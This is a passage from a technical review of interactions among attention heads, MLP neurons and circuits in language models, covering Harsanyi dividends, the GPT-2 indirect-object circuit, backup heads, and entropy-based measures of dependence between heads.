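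They also measured how much of the energy, the sum of squared Fourier coefficients, came from interactions. In the Fourier basis, the energy of the non-empty groups equals the variance of the fitted accuracies over all sets of heads. Interactions accounted for a much larger share of the energy in deeper layers. Most of the increase came from interactions within a layer, even though only about a third of the possible pairs are in the same layer (1,488 out of 4,560).

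The masking method may explain part of the result. After zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the layer to make up for the missing ones, doubling them if half the heads were left. Masking one head therefore changes the strength of the others. In a layer with only two heads that each add 1, the rescaled total is 2 whether one or both are active. The pair's dividend is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, although the heads simply add without rescaling. The distortion is much smaller in a layer of 32 heads with about half active, where rescaling puts only about 3% of the energy into interactions if the heads otherwise add.

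The use of accuracy as the metric is probably a more important source of interactions. Heads in the last layers affect the logits fairly directly, so their effects on the logits may be nearly additive, but the threshold for a correct answer creates interactions in accuracy even if there are none in the logits. Repeating the experiment with log-odds would show whether the increase in interactions in deeper layers comes from the heads or from scoring by accuracy.

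The random sets almost always keep between 33 and 63 of the 96 heads, so the energy describes a block with about half its heads missing. It may not apply to the intact model or to the nearly empty coalitions that determine low-order dividends. The coefficients can be converted into dividends, but their errors add up. The dividend of a pair is four times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of every group that contains the pair. In the three-head example, the coefficients of AB and ABC are −0.125 and −0.075, so the dividend of AB is −0.8. With 96 heads, 2^94 groups contain any given pair, and the fitted model sets nearly all their coefficients to zero.

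In a separate experiment on how training images affect an image classifier, Butler and colleagues used pair dividends to look for complementary images. For one picture of a frog, their rule selected redundant images of birds instead. They attribute this to strong interactions in larger groups.

A sparse result from ProxySPEX also does not prove that interactions among heads are sparse, because the method searches for a sparse description and will return one even if the true interactions are dense. Evidence of sparsity has to come from how well that description predicts the scores of new masks. With words and image patches as players, about 200 coefficients predicted these scores about as well as the full set from the trees. For heads, Butler and colleagues report the accuracy of pruned models, which tests the choice of a few sets of heads but not how well the description predicts scores across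 all sets.

Assuming hierarchy could also hide some interactions. Boosted trees did poorly on artificial data in which groups of five interacted without any effects from their subsets. The trees could likewise miss three heads that interact like the XOR bits, where no single head or pair has any effect. Two heads that are both needed would not cause this problem, because an AND function has equally large Fourier coefficients for all subsets of the group.

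### Tests on neurons and on heads with neurons

Few experiments measure how often the effects of a language model's components fail to add up. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured this for MLP neurons that influence how a model words a refusal. They scored the output by the difference in logits between words that typically begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In each of four models, they masked all 105 pairs of the 15 highest-ranked neurons. The additivity error is the absolute difference between a pair's joint effect and the sum of its separate effects, divided by the absolute value of the joint effect.

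| Model | Average error, same layer | Average error, different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The figures for Qwen3-4B include only pairs with at least one strong neuron. In Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons' separate effects averaged less than 0.07, which Liu and colleagues consider too close to the noise to interpret. Dividing by a very small joint effect makes the error look large even if the neurons hardly interact.

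In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons in different layers interacted about four times as strongly as neurons in the same layer. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that neurons in one layer receive the same input, so masking one does not change the activity of another. This is also true of attention heads in the same layer, yet Butler and colleagues found that interactions within layers became more important in the deeper layers of the same model. The difference may come from the scoring, since a logit difference has no threshold, or from masking two components instead of about 48. In addition, seven of the fifteen neurons were in Llama's last layer, where their effects can interact only through the final normalisation.

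The small errors in Qwen3-4B suggest that interactions among its most important refusal neurons are weak. But Liu and colleagues chose the neurons for their individual effects, and a neuron may have almost no individual effect if another can take over its role. Their sample could therefore exclude the redundant neurons that would interact most strongly.

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, tested attention heads together with MLP neurons in six models trained for medical questions. In each model, they masked a set of heads, a set of important neurons, and then both sets, and measured how much the margin between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer fell. The clearest interaction was in AlphaMed-8B, where the margin fell by 5.557 with the heads masked, 2.071 with the neurons masked, and 5.822 with both masked, which is 1.806 less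 than the sum of the separate drops. In the other five models, the joint drop ranged from 0.36 below the sum to 0.25 above it. Each figure comes from a single measurement, and Shreyas and colleagues interpret only the one for AlphaMed-8B.

They call the shortfall in AlphaMed-8B redundancy between heads and neurons, but it also arises when two parts act in series, as in the AND game. For example, the heads might bring a symptom from the question to the last position, where the neurons use it to raise the logit of the correct diagnosis. When two parts can stand in for each other, the opposite happens, and removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. The result for AlphaMed-8B therefore fits parts acting in series better than parts that back each other up.

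The experiment also provides little evidence about sparsity, because Shreyas and colleagues treat all the selected heads as one player and all the selected neurons as another. In AlphaMed-8B, the second player is 64 neurons. The shortfall of 1.806 could come from one head that supplies one neuron, or from thousands of small interactions, some of which may cancel.

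## Interactions in a circuit whose heads have known roles

Nobody knows what the masked heads in AlphaMed-8B do, so their interaction can't be checked against known roles. Researchers know much more about 26 heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. These heads solve the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", they make the model continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues described this circuit in 2023, after masking its heads both individually and in groups.

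| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
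| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Matter more once the name movers are masked |

The heads' roles predict how they should interact. Induction and S-inhibition heads work in series, so they should be complementary. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the same thing in different ways, so they should be at least partly redundant, as should name movers and their backups. The negative name movers oppose the name movers, but that alone does not predict an interaction, because opposing effects can simply add.

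The check is weakest for the backup heads. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang's team masked the three name movers and picked eight heads whose effect then exceeded a threshold of 2%, a choice the team called arbitrary. The label "backup" is therefore already based on an interaction, and only four of the eight heads behave like name movers.

### Four studies, two sign conventions

Four studies from 2026 measure interactions in this circuit. Aghilar and colleagues ran every coalition of ten heads, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured pairs and groups in the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues searched for backup heads. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli masked whole groups of heads and tested whether interactions help predict the effect of new masks. All four report results as a margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the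 repeated name.

The signs of these quantities are not directly comparable. The table gives the sign each would have for two heads that are both needed, as in an AND gate.

| Quantity | State of the other heads | Sign if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend of a pair | All masked | + |
| Aghilar and colleagues, pair scores | Every combination of the other eight | + |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one head and the rest of the model | The rest is the second player | + |
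| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, pairs of heads | All active | − |
| Gong and colleagues, pair terms | All active | − |
| Erramilli, pairs of groups | All active | − |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their score for a single head is the gain from having both the head and the rest of the model in their normal state, minus the gains from having each alone in that state, so a positive value means the head and the rest of the model complement each other. Their score for a pair of heads is a removal interaction, so a positive value usually means redundancy.

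### Heads that work in series

Aghilar and colleagues chose three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. They masked a head by replacing its output with its average over 30 sentences from a corrupted version of the task. The other 134 heads stayed active. They scored all 1,024 coalitions of the ten heads on five sets of 30 prompts.

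For each pair, the other eight heads form 256 contexts, and the pair has a discrete derivative in each. Aghilar and colleagues report the largest positive derivative as the pair's synergy and the absolute value of the most negative one as its redundancy. Because both scores are maxima rather than averages, one unusual context can determine a score, and a pair can score highly on both. Aghilar and colleagues later extended the analysis to 26 heads.

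| Pair of roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Previous-token and induction | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
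| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

The ten-head results for heads in series fit the predictions. A redundancy of 0.000 means that the derivative was not noticeably negative in any of the 256 contexts, including the one with all other heads masked and the one with all of them active. For pairs with this value, the dividend and the removal interaction must therefore indicate the same kind of relationship. The duplicate-token and induction heads instead have a synergy of 0.000, so they were never complementary in the ten-head game. This result is based on a single pair, heads 3.0 and 5.5 (layer 3, head 0 and layer 5, head 5, counting from zero).

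Pairs of heads with the same role match the predictions less well. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that two name movers, or two S-inhibition heads, would be mainly redundant, and they write that the prediction holds, but their ten-head figures show more synergy than redundancy in both groups. One possible reason is that name movers do harm in some contexts, since heads that duplicate each other's damage get a positive derivative, as synergistic heads do. The paper also gives about +0.193 as the largest difference between synergy and redundancy for any pair, which is impossible if the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average 0.380.

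The 26-head figures are less reliable. They presumably come from a sample, since 26 heads form 67 million coalitions. The maximum synergy between S-inhibition heads fell from 0.200 in the ten-head game to 0.148 in the 26-head game, which shows that the larger game's calculation missed at least one context with higher synergy. On the same prompts, the maximum could only stay the same or rise, because both games include the same six pairs and every context in the ten-head game is also a context in the larger one, with the extra 16 heads active. The set of 26 heads also differs from the circuit in the first table, with 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 in place of the backups 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9.

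Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide better evidence from the intact model. On 1,000 prompts, they masked a head by replacing its output with its output on a prompt with other names and no repetition. Their theorem splits the damage from masking any set of heads into the damage from masking each head alone, plus one term for every group of two or more heads in the set. These group terms are the removal interactions, and the theorem is Möbius inversion with "masked" and "active" exchanged. For the circuit of 26 heads, the sum has 26 single terms and 67,108,837 group terms.

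For two heads there is only one group term. Masking induction head 5.5 alone lowers the margin by 1.082, and masking S-inhibition head 8.6 alone lowers it by 1.214. Their removal interaction is −0.503, so masking both lowers the margin by 1.793 instead of 2.296. Masking the induction head removes its signal about the repetition, which leaves the S-inhibition head with less information to pass on, so masking that head too lowers the margin by less. The interaction is also negative for the other 35 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that feeds it. The two studies therefore agree on heads in series once their signs are converted.

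### Restoring one head and removing one head

Aghilar and colleagues score a single head by the gain from leaving it active while the other nine are masked. They state that this score equals ordinary activation patching, and that it barely detects name movers 9.9 and 10.0 and previous-token head 4.11. But ordinary patching of an intact model starts with all ten heads active and measures the damage from replacing one. The perfect rank correlation they report between their score and patching compares the score with itself.

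The table sets their scores beside two that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, all in units of the margin.

| Head | Role | Gain when active, other nine masked | Gain from inserting its normal output into a corrupted run | Damage when replaced in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | 1.09 | −0.47 |
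| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Replacing each of the three supposedly invisible heads in the intact model does between 0.29 and 0.45 of damage, and all three rank among the 12 most important of its 144 heads. This contrast is too large to ignore, although the columns should not match exactly because the replacement methods and prompts differ.

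A head can be restored in two ways, which give different results for name mover 9.9. In the middle column of scores, the experimenters insert an output that the head computed in a normal run, when it received the S-inhibition heads' signal about which name to avoid. That output contains the answer, so the margin rises by 2.58. In the coalition game, the head is active but computes its output from the input it receives while other heads are masked. Without the S-inhibition signal, it cannot distinguish the two names, so its gain is close to zero.

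The Harsanyi dividends of Qu and colleagues belong to the second type, since an active group in their coalitions also recomputes its output. This makes no difference within a single layer, because the players in a layer do not read one another's output. In a game that spans several layers, like this one, a late head's own dividend can be about zero even though the head writes the answer. Its contribution appears in the dividends of groups that also contain the earlier heads it depends on.

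### Backups for the name movers

The name movers write the correct answer, but the model performs almost as well without them. Gong and colleagues found that masking all three lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because the eight backups compensated. The backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Masking the name movers and the backups together lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

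Gong and colleagues wanted to find such backups without knowing them in advance. Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares two measurements for every other head in the model:

1. Mask the head in the intact model and record how the logits of all possible next tokens change.
2. Mask the name movers first, then the head, and record the further change.
3. Reduce each change to its size, which is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by the probability each token had in the intact model.
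4. Rank the heads by how much the size grows from the first measurement to the second.

A backup's effect grows from small to large between the two measurements. An irrelevant head's effect stays small, and the effect of a head that matters independently of the name movers stays the same.

The change in a head's effect also has an exact meaning in terms of interactions. Let u be the head and S the set of masked name movers. The damage from masking u after S, minus the damage from masking u alone, equals

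Σ R(T ∪ {u}), summed over every non-empty subset T of S

where R is the removal interaction. For three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three groups of three, and one group of four. Measuring all seven separately for 141 candidate heads would take 1,136 different masks, while the sum needs only 284 runs per prompt, counting the two that all candidates share.

Terms of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, so a near-zero sum does not show that a head has no interaction with any of the name movers. In figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, backup head 10.2 has a removal interaction of 0.146 with name mover 9.9, and the sum for all three name movers is 0.260. For head 10.10, the interaction with 9.9 is 0.050 but the sum is −0.015, because the other six terms are negative overall.

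The ranking also ignores the direction of each effect and uses only its size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that masking backup head 11.2 raises the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are masked. The head switches from harming to helping, and its summed interaction of 0.60 is the largest of the eight. However, the size of its effect on the margin falls from 0.36 to 0.24, so the method would rank the head low if it scored only the margin. Scoring all tokens may avoid this problem, but the growth score still isn't a signed interaction.

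Gong and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for masking heads one at a time in the intact model and 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Measuring each head's effect after the name movers were masked, without subtracting its effect beforehand, scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two effects.

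A high AUC is easier to reach here because Wang's team chose the eight backup heads with a very similar experiment. A score closer to their procedure, which directly measures how each head's contribution to the two names changes, reaches an even higher AUC of 0.971. Conditional co-ablation's AUC shows that the method can recover the outcome of a known knockout experiment without information about which answers matter, but it is weaker evidence that these eight heads are the correct set.

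Two control experiments are more persuasive. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. Masking each of the 16 best matches instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the backups do not respond to just any damage of the same size. In the other control, they masked the name movers but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not take over. The margin fell by a further 0.57, and by 0.90 for the eight heads at the top of Gong and colleagues' own ranking.

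They also tested whether normalisation alone causes the backups' growth. When they fixed the normalisation factors at their intact values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983. Normalisation therefore explains little of this redundancy, although it may still matter in the layers that Qu and colleagues measured.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup heads respond differently from one another. With the three name movers masked, the damage from masking head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effect of masking head 11.2 reversed direction. The damage rose by about 0.10 for 10.6 and 0.07 for 11.9. But for three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, it changed by no more than 0.02. A head can evidently do the same job as a name mover without being redundant with it. If both write the correct name regardless of what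 the other does, their effects add.

### Heads that oppose the name movers

Erramilli masked the name movers, the backups and the negative name movers as three groups, and calculated removal interactions between them. On one prompt template, masking the name movers lowered the margin by 0.463, masking the backups lowered it by 0.350, and masking both lowered it by 1.869. The interaction between these two groups is 1.055, in line with the compensation that Gong and colleagues observed.

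The interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers was larger. Erramilli masked heads by replacing each head's output with its average for the template, and averaged the interaction over eight prompt forms with 128 pairs of names. Masking only the negative name movers raised the margin by 2.270, and masking only the name movers lowered it by 0.304. If these effects added, masking both groups would raise the margin by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. The removal interaction is therefore 1.830.

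This happens because the negative name movers suppress a name that earlier heads have begun to copy. Masking the name movers leaves less of a copied name to suppress.

| Group | Contribution to the margin with name movers active | Contribution with name movers masked | Removal interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Negative name movers | −2.27 | −0.44 | 1.83 |

Both interactions are positive, so the dividend is negative in a game between the name movers and either group. Qu and colleagues would interpret both as implicit competition. But the backups push towards the same answer as the name movers and replace them when necessary, while the negative name movers push against that answer. The contributions distinguish the two cases even though the dividend has the same sign in both.

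Unlike in the earlier two-head example, the opposition here appears as an interaction, because the negative name movers respond to what the name movers write. The name movers contribute 2.13 to the margin when the negative name movers are masked and only 0.30 when the latter are active. "Competition" describes these two groups reasonably well, although the evidence for it is the direction of each group's effect.

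The other studies agree on the sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that negative name mover 10.7 lowers the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are masked. In the 26-head game, Aghilar and colleagues found that negative name movers and S-inhibition heads have a redundancy score 0.877 higher than their synergy score. They call this redundancy, although the negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads and cannot replace them.

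The single effects depend on the replacement value. With zeros in place of averages, Erramilli still found that name movers interact more strongly with negative name movers (1.681) than with backups (1.268). However, the same figures imply that masking only the name movers with zeros raises the margin by about 0.12, so an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that the three heads that copy the right answer are slightly harmful.

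Erramilli also tested whether the interactions predict anything beyond the masks used to measure them. The test applied 240 masks, most of which removed only part of each group, to 256 pairs of names. A baseline model predicted the margin from the number of heads masked in each group, with a flexible curve for each group and no interactions. Erramilli then added interactions between the counts and compared the two models' predictions on held-out masks.

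| Interactions in the model | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name movers and backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

These results show how well a short list of interactions predicts the effects of new masks, which is evidence that was missing for the sparse descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B. One interaction accounts for most of the improvement. The interaction with the backups adds little, even though Erramilli deliberately included many masks that removed at least two name movers, which is when backups should matter most. This is probably because the backups differ so much from one another. If the response comes mainly from two of the eight, knowing how many backups are masked does little to predict it.

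The three candidate interactions came from prior knowledge of the circuit, so the test does not show that a search through all pairs would have found them. Pairwise interactions also leave out the interaction among all three groups. When Erramilli masked all three completely, this interaction was 0.319 with averages as the replacement and 0.601 with zeros.

### The circuit and the rest of the model

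Even when the roles of the 26 heads in the circuit are known, the other 118 heads still matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing all the heads lowered the margin less than replacing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

Treating the circuit as one player and the remaining heads as another explains the result. Replacing only the heads outside the circuit lowers the margin by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is masked, replacing the outside heads raises the margin by 1.08, so they push the model towards the wrong name. The removal interaction is −2.52, and the dividend in this two-player game is +2.52.

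The outside heads help in one state and harm in the other, so no single number could describe what they contribute, and this dividend would stay positive on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, including probability. The dividend doesn't show which of the 118 heads depend on which part of the circuit.

The result also matters for the choice between dividends and removal interactions. A game with only the 26 circuit heads as players starts with the other 118 heads active, and its starting margin is about 1.07 lower than that of a game with all 144 heads, which starts with every head masked. Every dividend in the smaller game is therefore calculated by restoring circuit heads to a model whose other heads favour the wrong name.

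### Other tasks and other models

The IOI circuit is only one mechanism in one small model, and the effects of its heads vary widely between prompts. For 22 of its 26 heads, the gain from inserting the head's normal output into a corrupted run has a standard deviation across prompts larger than the absolute value of its mean. Using 1,000 prompts makes the mean precise, but the gain on a particular prompt may have the opposite sign.

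In the same model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work had described the first MLPs as mostly a chain, in which each relies on those before it. The removal interactions were negative for four of the six pairs of these MLPs, as expected for a chain. The other two pairs, both involving the layer 2 MLP, were redundant. In one of them, masking the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and masking the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, but masking both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate drops. Although these interactions are between MLPs rather than heads, they show that measuring interactions can correct a description of a circuit as well as confirm it.

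Toy models with a fully known mechanism contain few interactions, which limits their use as a test. Tracr is a program that turns hand-written code into a working transformer. In 99 of 129 such transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction between any component and the paths around it, so a method could pass every test on these models without measuring an interaction. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the components rarely affect one another's contribution.

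Evidence from larger trained models is weaker. Gong and colleagues applied conditional co-ablation to eight models from six other families, looking for induction heads that take over from masked ones. When they added heads to an incomplete circuit, the method's choices worked better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next strongest induction heads in only five, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. On several groups of heads with documented roles, the method's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measurement of how much each head compensated, far lower than one would expect from its AUC of 0.941 on the name movers.

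Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, searched for an IOI circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using prompts with five different pairs of names. One component appeared in the circuit for all five pairs, but the rest varied with the names. The interaction between a head and an MLP in different layers was measurable for three of the five pairs. Khemais tested whether the sign of the sum of the two separate effects predicted the sign of the interaction. It did for two pairs but failed for "Sarah" and "Tom", where masking either component alone did damage but the removal interaction was −0.117. Three cases are too few to settle whether a simple rule exists, but Khemais also gives a mathematical reason to expect none. The interaction depends on how a change in the earlier layer passes through the layers in between and on how the later component responds to it,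 and neither can be determined from the two separate effects.

Describing some behaviour may not require interactions. Erramilli measured how interventions on Qwen2.5-7B change its tendency to refuse requests. After a simple correction for the size of the interventions, an additive model predicted the effect of new interventions with an R² of 0.983, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve the predictions.

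## Statistical dependence between heads as a measure of interaction

The interactions described so far come from masking heads and measuring how the answer changes. Several studies from 2026 instead leave the model intact, record what each head does on many inputs, and calculate how closely the records are related. This relationship is different from an interaction measured by masking, because two heads can vary together even if their effects on the answer simply add, and heads that are both needed for the answer can vary independently.

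Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, explain why the two questions need separate answers. In their example, three magnetic spins form a triangle, and each pair tends to point in opposite directions. Each spin has only two possible directions, so the three cannot all differ from one another. The total dependence among the spins is larger than the sum of the three pairwise dependences, even though the spins influence one another only in pairs.

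### Entropy, mutual information and co-information

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over every possible value x

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

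I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

It is zero if the variables are independent and can never be negative. Co-information extends the formula to three variables:

I(X;Y;Z) = (sum of the three single entropies) − (sum of the three pair entropies) + H(X,Y,Z)

This equals the mutual information of X and Y minus their mutual information once Z is known. A positive value means that the three variables mostly repeat the same information, and a negative value means that some information appears only when they are combined. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) illustrates the positive extreme with three copies of one bit and the negative extreme with XOR, where the third bit is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1.

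| Three variables | Entropy of each | Entropy of each pair | Entropy of all three | Mutual information of each pair | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The alternating signs are the same as those in the Harsanyi dividend. *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2022) shows that mutual information is the Möbius inversion of entropy, multiplied by −1 for groups with an even number of variables. If the value of a coalition is its joint entropy, the dividend of a pair is therefore the negative of its mutual information, and the dividend of a group of three is its co-information.

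These quantities use the same algebra as output-based dividends but do not distinguish the same patterns. Jansma calculates the co-information of two independent input bits and the output of a logic gate, and gets about −0.189 bits for both AND and OR. If the output is used as the score, the dividend of the two inputs is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Co-information is negative for both gates because the inputs are independent but become dependent once the output is known. Two heads that can substitute for each other could therefore appear synergistic if their activity varies independently.

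### Joint entropy as the value of a coalition

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, calculates Harsanyi dividends from entropy. The paper starts from a theory that treats each head as an agent minimising variational free energy. After several simplifying assumptions, the value of a coalition depends only on the joint entropy of its heads' recorded outputs, not on the correct answer. No heads are masked. Those outside the coalition stay active, but their outputs are left out of the calculation.

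For each of 500 GSM8K questions, Bouchaffra recorded which positions a head in BERT, GPT-2 or TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) attended to most, and treated the resulting sequence as a single symbol. Pairs of heads had dividends of about 5.4 to 6.2 in GPT-2's first layer, and nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer had a dividend of 6.215. Every triple that Bouchaffra computed in the three models had a negative dividend, such as −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 in GPT-2's first layer. Bouchaffra interprets these negative values as redundancy among the three heads.

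The signs of the dividends depend on which of the paper's formulas is used. The main text sets a coalition's value equal to its entropy and uses the standard Möbius formula, which makes a pair's dividend minus its mutual information, but it then gives the dividend as plus the mutual information. An appendix adds an extra minus sign to the formula, which is equivalent to using minus the entropy as the value. The published numbers follow the appendix, so the triple value of −5.403 corresponds to a co-information of +5.403, and "redundancy" is the right word for it. Under the main text's formula, every pair's dividend would be negative and every triple's would be positive.

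### The ceiling at 500 questions

The sizes of the dividends raise a more serious problem. If a head produces a different symbol for each of the 500 questions, every symbol has a frequency of 1/500, and the estimated entropy is ln 500, or 6.215 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). No estimate from these frequencies can be higher, either for one head or for twelve heads together.

Most of BERT's pair dividends equal this ceiling. If both heads give every question its own symbol, each head's entropy and their joint entropy are all 6.215, so their estimated mutual information is 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215. The few slightly lower values, such as 6.204, are also consistent with this. Each time a head gives two questions the same symbol, its entropy falls by 0.0028, and four such repeats reduce 6.215 to 6.204.

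GPT-2's triple value follows from the same assumption. Suppose heads 0 and 2 are at the ceiling, head 1 has an entropy of 5.403, and every joint entropy is at the ceiling. Writing L for ln 500, the co-information is

L + 5.403 + L − 3L + L = 5.403

With the appendix's minus sign, this gives the published value of −5.403. Bouchaffra also notes that head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. Under the same assumption, every pair that includes head 1 would have a dividend equal to head 1's entropy, which fits the lowest published pair values of about 5.4. The triple value may therefore be only the entropy of one head, with no information about three-way relationships.

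When every head is at the ceiling, the value function is 0 for the empty coalition and 6.215 for every other one. This is 6.215 times the OR game, in which any one player is enough to get the full value. Its dividends alternate in sign with group size, and the appendix's minus sign makes them positive for pairs and negative for triples. So the pattern Bouchaffra reports would appear in any model whose heads give nearly every question a distinct symbol.

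The symbols are likely to be distinct because each one is a whole sequence of positions, and two questions rarely produce the same sequence, if only because the questions differ in length. If a random number generator replaced one of the heads and produced a new number for each question, the estimated mutual information would still reach the ceiling of 6.215, although the true value would be zero.

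A larger sample would show whether the ceiling explains the results. The ceiling rises to 6.908 with 1,000 questions and to 8.517 with 5,000. If BERT's pair dividends rise by 0.693, or ln 2, each time the sample doubles, they reflect only the number of questions, whereas if they level off, they begin to reflect the heads themselves. Another check would pair one head's symbols with the other head's symbols from different questions. This destroys any real relationship, so the estimate should fall sharply, but it will stay at 6.215 if all the symbols are distinct.

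More questions alone might not make the measure useful. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, with N samples, a lower bound on mutual information that holds reliably for every distribution cannot exceed about 2 ln N + 5. Increasing N from 500 to 5,000 raises this limit only from 17.4 to 22.0 nats. It would help more to record a simpler symbol for each head, such as which of four distance ranges contains the token that the last token attends to most strongly. Three heads would then have 64 possible combinations, so 500 questions would give an average of about eight per combination.

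### The pruning test

Bouchaffra uses the dividends to choose which heads to remove. A head's score is its entropy plus half of its mutual information with every other head in the layer. This approximates the Shapley value by ignoring groups of three or more heads. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity on GSM8K, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 28.4 to 30.1 with 5% of heads removed, 31.6 with 10%, and 33.4 with 20%. Removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0, but random pruning was sometimes better when up to about 12% of heads were removed.

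If joint entropies are at the ceiling, the score uses no information about interactions. The mutual information of heads i and j is then H(i) + H(j) − L, and for a layer of 12 heads the score becomes

score(i) = 6 H(i) + a constant that is the same for every head in the layer

The score therefore ranks the heads in a layer by their own entropy. The natural baseline is pruning by entropy alone, which would remove the same heads if the ceiling applies throughout GPT-2. The advantage over random pruning may be real, but in that case it would show that heads with less varied attention patterns matter less, which can be shown without game theory. The paper also does not report the spread of the random baseline, so it is unclear how often random pruning does as well.

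Ignoring groups larger than pairs can also change the ranking of heads. A layer of 12 heads has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and at the ceiling a triple's dividend is about as large as a pair's. If entropy is the value function throughout, the exact Shapley value of head i is H(i)/11 plus a constant. Truncating it after pairs, with the correct signs, gives −4H(i) plus a constant, which reverses the ranking. The published score keeps the exact ranking only because it adds the mutual information instead of subtracting it.

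Bouchaffra argues that removing low-scoring heads keeps the model close to an equilibrium of the underlying game. This guarantee concerns the collective free energy, and Bouchaffra does not connect it to perplexity or correct answers.

### Information that two heads carry from one token to the next

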